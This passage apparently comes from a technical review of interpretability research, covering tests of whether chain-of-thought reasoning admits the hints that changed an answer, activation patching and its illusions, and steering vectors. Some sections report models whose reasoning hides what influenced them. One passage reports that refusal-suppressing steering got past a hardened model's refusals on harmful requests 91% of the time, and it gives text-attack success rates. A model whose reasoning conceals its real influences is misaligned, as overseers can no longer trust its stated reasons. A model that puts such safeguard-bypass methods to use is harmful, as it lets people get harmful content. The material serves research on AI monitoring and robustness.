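Another test adds a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B," instead of editing the reasoning. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The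 rates depend partly on how acknowledgements are judged, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The test's strength is that the tester knows what was added. But adding any sentence may cause some switches by chance, so the test needs a matched baseline.

What the silence means is more disputed. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint:

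faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over questions. Here *n* is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. For the professor hint, one small model reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while two others stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra samples hardly helped.

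Faithful@16 can be high even when few samples mention the hint. If 10 of 100 samples mention it, faithful@16 is 84%, but someone who reads a single chain of thought has only a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

Macar and colleagues provide better evidence that reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't mention the hint that influenced it. They took reasoning of this kind and moved its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer through many slightly biased steps, though someone reading it would not learn where the bias came from.

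*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint in the model's reasoning, for instance an instruction to leave out Einstein because of a hatred of humans. As with other prefills, a model that later gives a different reason may be hiding the planted one, or may be right that the planted reason was never its own.

### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse each other and asked 15 models each question ten times. One pair asks whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. In a larger sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question 198 times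 out of 200, but wrongly answered no to the second 126 times out of 200. In the example they show, the model compared hemispheres to answer the first question, but for the second it argued that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other.

A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Better filtering of ambiguous questions had lowered these rates from an earlier range of 3.2–19.6%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the material is still ambiguous, so ambiguity could account for most of the pairs counted as unfaithful in the models with the lowest rates.

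The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. The model may lean towards "no" and then produce reasons for it, or the new word order may lead it to recall different facts. In a typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs had different facts but the same argument, which either explanation could produce. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which differences in recall cannot explain. The test also misses any bias that affects both questions consistently.

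The two tests gave very different results for the same models. DeepSeek-R1 failed to mention 61% of the hints that changed its answer, but only 0.37% of the reversed pairs revealed misleading reasoning. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of cases in which a known cue had changed the answer, while the second is a share of all pairs. Neither estimates how often the model's reasoning misleads people in ordinary use.

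Some cues are both controlled and ordinary, such as the name on a job application. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a particular race and gender. They chose eight résumés on which its decisions varied. On average, differences in what the model wrote about the candidates' experience accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview rates between Black women and white men. That share comes from a regression and may be too high, since some of the sentences may only reflect a decision the model had already made.

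## Swapping and corrupting internal activations

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations on one input with values from another input, to test what that part does. Researchers can use it to find where in the network a fact such as a purchase date affects the answer, which they cannot learn by editing the text. But it can easily put the model in a state that no text would produce.

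### Copying one component across

The method runs the model three times. For the headphone request, the runs could be:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the request with the purchase date of 3 March and answers yes. The researcher saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the same request with the date 3 January and answers no.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the January request again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

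The component may be an attention head, which moves information between token positions, or an MLP, which processes each position separately. If the answer moves back towards yes, the component probably carries information about the date that later layers use. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference LD, which is the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no":

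recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the component recovers 3/6, or half, of the difference.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this measure over the probability of the correct answer, because some components work against the correct answer and that probability can fail to reveal them. In one experiment, the corrupted run gave the correct answer a probability of only 3%, so no component could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. The probability measure missed one of two heads that earlier research had found to hurt performance.

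### Noise or a natural replacement

Changing 3 March to 3 January is a token replacement, and the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary message. The other common method adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, the vectors that represent those words at the network's input. This method doesn't need a matching second prompt, but no text would produce the noisy embeddings.

Zhang and Nanda tried both noise and token replacement on the same tasks and got different results. They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", restoring the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an influential earlier claim that models retrieve facts in the MLPs of their early-middle layers. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. The peak under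 noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

To look for a cause, Zhang and Nanda examined GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified "name mover" heads, which attend to the name that appears only once and copy it. On the unaltered sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer becomes "John" and the attention shifts to that name. When noise is added to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

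The split alone is weak evidence that noise broke the mechanism, because a working mechanism might also divide its attention if it lacked information about which name occurred twice. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference (1.04) after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had probably disrupted something else as well. Noise also made an early head look harmful, although that head normally helps detect the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and recommend token replacement whenever a suitable second prompt exists.

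Token replacement finds only the components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of". This reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or expect a country as the answer. Adding noise might reveal these too, but the results depend heavily on how much is added. With slightly less noise than usual, a model can still give the correct answer.

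The results also depend on which words researchers corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause, nearly every version of the method detected all three.

### Mixing two natural states

Even if both prompts are ordinary, the patched run combines activations that may never occur together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls off-manifold states divergent and shows that patching can easily produce them.

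Suppose a layer's state consists of only two numbers, and its natural states fill a disc with centre *c* and radius *r*. The states *c* + (*r*, 0) and *c* + (0, *r*) both lie on the edge of the disc. Copying the first number of *c* + (*r*, 0) into *c* + (0, *r*) gives *c* + (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, at a distance of *r*√2 from the centre.

The same problem affects nearly every shape. A researcher can reach any combination of the values that each coordinate takes in a region by copying one coordinate at a time between its points. If every mixture stays inside the region, the region must contain all these combinations. Among convex regions, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

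The proof shows only that some mixtures leave the region. If natural states fill the disc evenly and the researcher picks pairs at random, about 9% of mixtures fall outside it.

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. (Researchers also add vectors in this way to steer a model's behaviour.)
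- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and the researcher substitutes this approximation for the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a state to copy, choosing the part whose replacement changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

Grant and colleagues compared the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than when they compared natural states with each other. The result shows that edited states commonly diverge from natural ones, but they stress that this does not invalidate the methods.

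### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it has no effect on the later computation that a claim is about. Suppose the next step multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*. Any change *v* with *Wv* = 0 leaves the result alone, since *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. More generally, *v* is harmless for a function ψ on a set of states *X* if

ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter a middle layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

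Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and this pathway affects the result. The patch can then produce the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a state of four numbers that feeds three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
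- unit 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the B states should turn them into A.

| State | Numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
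|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network classifies both edited states as A. The edited B1 gets its whole score from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states, so this result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A. The edited B2 gets its score from unit 1, which A1 also uses. The patch therefore changes B1's class by activating a hidden pathway but doesn't change B2's class that way, contrary to Grant and colleagues' conclusion that it works only through such a pathway.

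Grant and colleagues also propose a repair, which moves each edited state to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural A states. Here the region is the line segment from A1 to A2, and the point nearest to both edited states is its midpoint, the average A state. After the repair, neither state counts as A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But the midpoint is the only point on the segment that scores 0. The repair therefore removes both the effect that depends on unit 1 and the one that depends on unit 3, so it doesn't test divergence alone. Holding unit 3 at its natural value of 0 would separate the two effects, because the edited B1 would then score 0 while the edited B2 would still score 0.25.

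A hidden pathway can also have a delayed effect. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a context signal that favours C. The network still classifies the edited B1 as A when the signal is weak, but switches to C when the signal exceeds 0.75. For natural states, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to cause this switch. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts with a weak signal would miss the change.

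### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a way for methods like DAS to find hidden pathways. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching along it turns the state *h* into

*h* + (*v* · *h*′ − *v* · *h*) *v*,

where *h*′ is the state on the other input. The patch can work only if the two states differ along *v* and a change along *v* can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts. One part is disconnected, meaning that it differs between inputs but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, meaning that later layers respond to it but it hardly varies on natural inputs.

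Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. An input *x* produces three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*. The signal therefore passes through *h*₃, while *h*₁ is disconnected from the output and *h*₂ is dormant. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The change came from *h*₂, which is 0 on every natural input, while *h*₃ stayed at 1, so the patch only appears to have transferred the signal.

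Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the same task with two names. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name, and the percentage of cases in which the model then predicted the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended result.

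| Part copied | MLP: reduction | MLP: wrong name | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Copying the whole MLP state did not have the intended effect, but copying one direction within it did. Most of that effect vanished when the direction's disconnected part was removed, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

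Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural states usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can have a disconnected part too. For example, everyone agrees that *h*₃ carries the signal in the copying network, so they apply the test to it. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

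That 20% assumes the remainder keeps its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. Their criticism of the test still holds in another form, because the remainder of the illusory direction points the same way as the remainder of *h*₃ and so also keeps its full effect after rescaling. In this small network, the test cannot distinguish the direction that carries the signal from the illusory one.

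Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Because the model gets 91.6% of the answers right, they regard a patch that changes only 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any structure. The logit difference can fall by half without changing a prediction, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Such close probabilities are not typical of this task, however. GPT-2 favours the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference would lower this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, so even a partial shift from one of them matters. The dispute is therefore partly about which score to trust. A researcher who counted changed predictions would probably have discarded the MLP direction, but relying only on logit differences could also have been misleading.

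Makelov and colleagues reported a similar effect for factual recall, but Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger there. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return one memorised answer, so it is weak evidence about directions that DAS learns from many examples.

The two teams agree on some points. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the task with two names, the direction they found changed about 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also recommend the residual stream, because all later layers read from it. They acknowledge that their copying network has no single correct description, since rotating its three hidden values makes the illusory direction look like the real one. But they argue that real models are different because heads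 and MLPs are separate parts with distinct functions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Let Δ be the difference between the original state and the one patched in, and let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. Ignoring higher-order terms, patching along a direction *d* of length 1 has the effect (*d* · *w*)(*d* · Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w* · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

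For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1), so that the inputs differ only in the first coordinate, which does not affect the output. Copying the whole state has no effect, because *w* · Δ = 0. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.5. Both directions combine a disconnected part, (1, 0), with a dormant part, (0, 1), as Makelov and colleagues described.

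Training favours such directions if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B film reviews and patched its last state before the output. Patching a direction found by standard DAS moved the output 3.0 times as far as patching the whole state, and this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across the six small models they compared. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. This comparison would have raised suspicion about the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which had an effect of 46.7% when the whole state had −8%. Even the accepted direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so part of its effect may come from the training objective. The comparison would not expose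 the illusion in the copying network, where both patches give an output of 5.

### Keeping edited states close to natural ones

One remedy is to penalise divergence while DAS is learning. For each edited state *ĥ*, Grant and colleagues average natural states that have the properties the edit should produce, and call the average *h*\*. The counterfactual latent loss is

*L* = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*\*‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*\*),

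which is smallest when the two vectors coincide. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the success rate of DAS. On a toy task with ten classes, training with a version of this loss instead of the usual one cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% with the usual loss and 99.9% with the new one.

On a harder toy test, Grant and colleagues trained DAS on some classes and tested it on others. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy (*R*² = 0.73), but the runs used different training objectives, so divergence may not be the cause. Grant and colleagues point out that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The target can also be poor, because an average of natural states may not behave like any of them. In the four-number example, the average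 of the A states does not count as A.

Other researchers do not change the patch but flag suspicious results. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures how far a patched state lies from the average natural state, relative to the natural spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and flags distant states. It classifies a flagged patch as harmless if the patch has little effect on the reward and as pernicious if the effect is large.

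Neither distance nor effect size shows which pathway a patch uses. In the four-number example, the edited B1 and B2 are each 0.5 away from the segment of natural A states, and both edits change the class, but only the edited B1 depends on a normally inactive unit.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such checks by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added units stay inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so they do not affect the model's normal answers. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the units off to see whether the success depended on them, which would make it false. They then measured how well each check separated false successes from genuine ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

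Two common measures of distance from natural states never scored above 0.62. On a task with gendered pronouns, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small push, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Their design contributes to this because they set the units to become active just outside the natural range. Distance might work better for pathways that need a large departure from natural states.

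Their own check forces each MLP neuron in the layers after the patch back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the four-number example, it would cancel the edited B1's score and leave the edited B2's unchanged. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations of neurons did better in most of these cases but still failed in some.

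DAS often used the planted pathways. When these pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less useful when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the part of the state that carries the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still depended on planted pathways.

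In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their natural range. This suggests that hidden pathways relying on such neurons are rare, because the same check caught 80% to 94% of false successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range. It caught at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, so Liu and Chen could have missed real pathways of that kind even if they were common. They also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside MLPs.

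The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a subject-verb agreement task. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main direction in which natural states vary and from the direction it would normally choose, 49 of its 154 successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. They call these cases only candidates, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism and later layers may compensate when the check restricts a neuron.

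## How steering vectors leave the range of natural activations

A tester steers a model's behaviour by adding the same vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations at a chosen layer, usually at every token position. Even a vector built entirely from ordinary text can push the model into a state that ordinary text would not produce.

### Building and adding a vector

Most steering vectors come from pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property, such as a warm and a curt reply to the same customer. The tester runs the model on each text, records the activation *a* at the chosen layer, usually at the last token, and averages the differences:

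*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*a*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*x*ᵢ⁻)],

where *x*ᵢ⁺ is the text with the property, *x*ᵢ⁻ is the text without it and *N* is the number of pairs. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 pairs for each property. To steer the model, the tester replaces each activation *h* with

*h* + λ*v*,

where λ is the strength. A negative strength pushes the model away from the property.

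Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, and all natural activations lie on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). In one pair, the curt reply gives (5, 0) and the warm reply gives (3, 4). In another, the curt reply gives (4, 3) and the warm reply gives (0, 5). The differences are (−2, 4) and (−4, 2), so their average is *v* = (−3, 3). The table shows the effect of adding *v* to the activation (4, 3).

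| Strength | Steered activation | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0 |
| 1/3 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| 1/2 | (2.5, 4.5) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (1, 6) | 1.08 |
| 2 | (−2, 9) | 4.22 |

All four replies are ordinary text, but steering at full strength moves the activation off the circle. At a strength of 1/3, the steered activation happens to land on the circle again, at the natural activation of one of the warm replies. The outcome also depends on the starting point. At full strength, (5, 0) moves to (2, 3), which is 1.39 inside the circle instead of outside it.

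### Straight and curved paths

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's natural activations formed a curve. They then steered in a straight line from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700. When the predictions centred on 500, they were much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

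The extra spread is an unwanted side effect, but it does not prove that the model was in an impossible state. When a real list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the same model's predictions also became too wide and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

The loop of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, described at the start, is another such curve. Wurgaft and colleagues scored how natural the model's output stays along straight and curved paths between two answers. They first fitted a curve *M* through the model's average output probabilities for each answer in ordinary use. If *p*(*t*) is the output at point *t* along a steering path, the score is

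*E* = ∫₀¹ min *d*(*p*(*t*), *q*) d*t*, with *d*(*p*, *q*) = −log Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ),

where the minimum is over all outputs *q* on *M*. The distance *d* is 0 when the two outputs are identical, so a lower score means more natural output.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path scored 2.8 times as high on average. Near its midpoint, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

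The curved path has a built-in advantage, because it passes through the average activations for the intermediate answers, and the outputs for those same answers define the standard. In a second experiment, which is less open to this objection, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output follow *M*. The resulting path resembled the curve of natural activations more than a straight line did (*R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages).

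The curved method requires a labelled average for every answer and a known order, which weekdays have but a property such as warmth does not. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead learned a path from output probabilities. Steering along this path produced more natural outputs than the earlier methods for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. They claim that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned from a few hundred facts per task, each in about 21 wordings, but not that a true smooth manifold exists. Whether a steered state counts as off-manifold therefore depends partly on how the researchers constructed the manifold.

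Finlayson and colleagues believe that later layers correct errors, and that steering works by moving an activation from one natural region to another. If so, an activation that leaves the natural range at one layer may not make the rest of the run abnormal. Later layers would correct a weak push, while a stronger one could lead to a state close to one that ordinary text produces.

### Whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state

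Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt puts a model in exactly the state that steering produces. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 when the model's initial weights are random. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Let *r̃* be the steered activation on one prompt and *r*′ the natural activation on another. Both depend on the model's weights Θ. Define *g*(Θ) = ‖*r*′(Θ) − *r̃*(Θ)‖², which is zero only if the two activations match.
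2. If the network uses smooth functions of a common kind, *g* is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, *x*² − 1 is zero only at −1 and 1.
3. One choice of weights with *g* > 0 rules out the first possibility. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand, setting most of them to zero.
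4. Random initial weights have no chance of landing in a set with no volume. To extend this to trained models, the proof relies on earlier work showing that training preserves a similar property of natural activations.
5. There are only countably many prompts, and combining countably many sets with no volume gives another set with no volume. So almost surely no prompt matches.

The result holds for random vectors and for difference-of-means vectors. A tester could choose a vector that makes the steered activation match another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next token.

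For difference-of-means vectors, the proof assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt of a group. Chat templates break this condition because they start every prompt with the same tokens, although the proof would probably work with a weaker condition.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not distinguish a powerful steering vector from harmless noise, because almost any change to an activation would satisfy it. The states that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space, so a random shift, however small, will almost surely miss all of them. If a tester added noise of one part in a billion to the assistant's activations on the headphone request, no prompt would reproduce the result exactly, but the assistant would almost certainly still accept the return.

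It also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Mishra and colleagues leave open when rounding could make a prompt's activations match a steered state, and how close the two can get. The argument that steering creates unnatural states therefore depends on measured distances and behaviour.

Distances were measured in two searches for a matching prompt, using three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One steering vector suppressed refusals, and another gave the model an "evil" persona. Each vector was tested on ten prompts.

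The first search rebuilds a prompt from its activations one token at a time. At each position, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one whose activation matches. On natural activations, the distance to the right token was close to zero, and the search recovered the original prompts. On steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt. When the search instead accepted the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

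This evidence is weaker than it appears. In these models, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it has at most one natural value per token in the vocabulary. Almost any sizeable shift would produce an activation that matches none of these values. The search also covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so it cannot find a longer prompt that produces a similar state later in the text.

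In the second search, which allows longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a request. They then measured how far the activations on the words of the request and the reply were from the steered activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, this distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, yet with 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. In the other two models, the distance grew only slightly.

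These results suggest that examples and steering change the behaviour in different ways. But a long prefix could alter activations for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A baseline of equally long, harmless examples would show how much of the distance comes from the longer context alone.

A model can behave in similar ways from different internal states. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama 3.2 1B to copy a steered reply, it reproduced the text word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a related result, that different vectors at one layer can have roughly the same effect on behaviour. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that input text could reproduce the behaviour of a "reply in German" vector almost perfectly, though how well this works depends on the concept.

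Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's failure under steering does not imply that a prompt could cause the same failure. Their clearest example is a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand changes to its activations. On 572 harmful requests, a simple text attack never got past its refusals, while steering did so 91% of the time. But the text attack also worked on the other six models they tested, succeeding 77% to 99.7% of the time, compared with at least 98% for steering.

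The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked common refusal phrases, so these rates may include some useless replies. A stronger text attack might also have worked on the trained model.

### What happens as strength grows

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate a model's preference for a property from its ability to complete the task, which they call utility. For each prompt, such as a request for a restaurant review, they take one answer with the property and one without it. If the model gives these answers probabilities *P*₊ and *P*₋, then

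preference = log(*P*₊/*P*₋) and utility = log[*U*/(1 − *U*)], where *U* = *P*₊ + *P*₋.

Suppose steering changes the two probabilities from 3% and 1% to 0.3% and 0.01%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, but utility falls from −3.2 to −5.8. The model now favours the positive review more strongly but is less likely to write either one.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference typically changed in a nearly straight line at low strengths and then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain both curves by validity decay, the idea that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. For positive strengths, they model validity as

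*D*(λ) = [1 + (λ − λ₊)²/*L*]^(−*p*),

where λ₊ is the strength at which the straight line meets the manifold again (1/3 in the example with the circle), and *L* and *p* control how fast validity falls. Utility is then a constant times *D*(λ) plus an offset, and preference is (αλ + β)*D*(λ) + *b*, where α measures how well the vector lines up with the property.

Increasing the steering strength can weaken the intended effect. For example, with λ₊ = 0, *L* = 4, *p* = 1, α = 1 and the other constants at zero, preference rises from 0.8 at strength 1 to 1.0 at strength 2, then falls back to 0.8 at strength 4.

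The formulas fit the measurements well, with *R*² above 0.95 in most settings. But this does not establish the cause, because Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists and do not measure how far any activation is from it. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers when it covers both positive and negative strengths, so it could fit many smooth curves. Utility is also an imperfect measure of competence, because it falls if steering makes the model favour a third answer, even a good one.

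Braun and colleagues steered the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Quality fell substantially at steering strengths above 2. Models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the source. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the steered property. Larger models withstood stronger steering before their summaries deteriorated.

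Invented facts are a particular problem for a stress test because the output can still look normal, whereas repeated words make it obvious that something has gone wrong. Suppose a tester adds a warmth vector to the shop's assistant, and it falsely tells a customer that returns are free for a year. The tester might conclude that a friendly tone makes the assistant dishonest, but the vector may simply have been strong enough to disrupt the assistant's use of the shop's policy.

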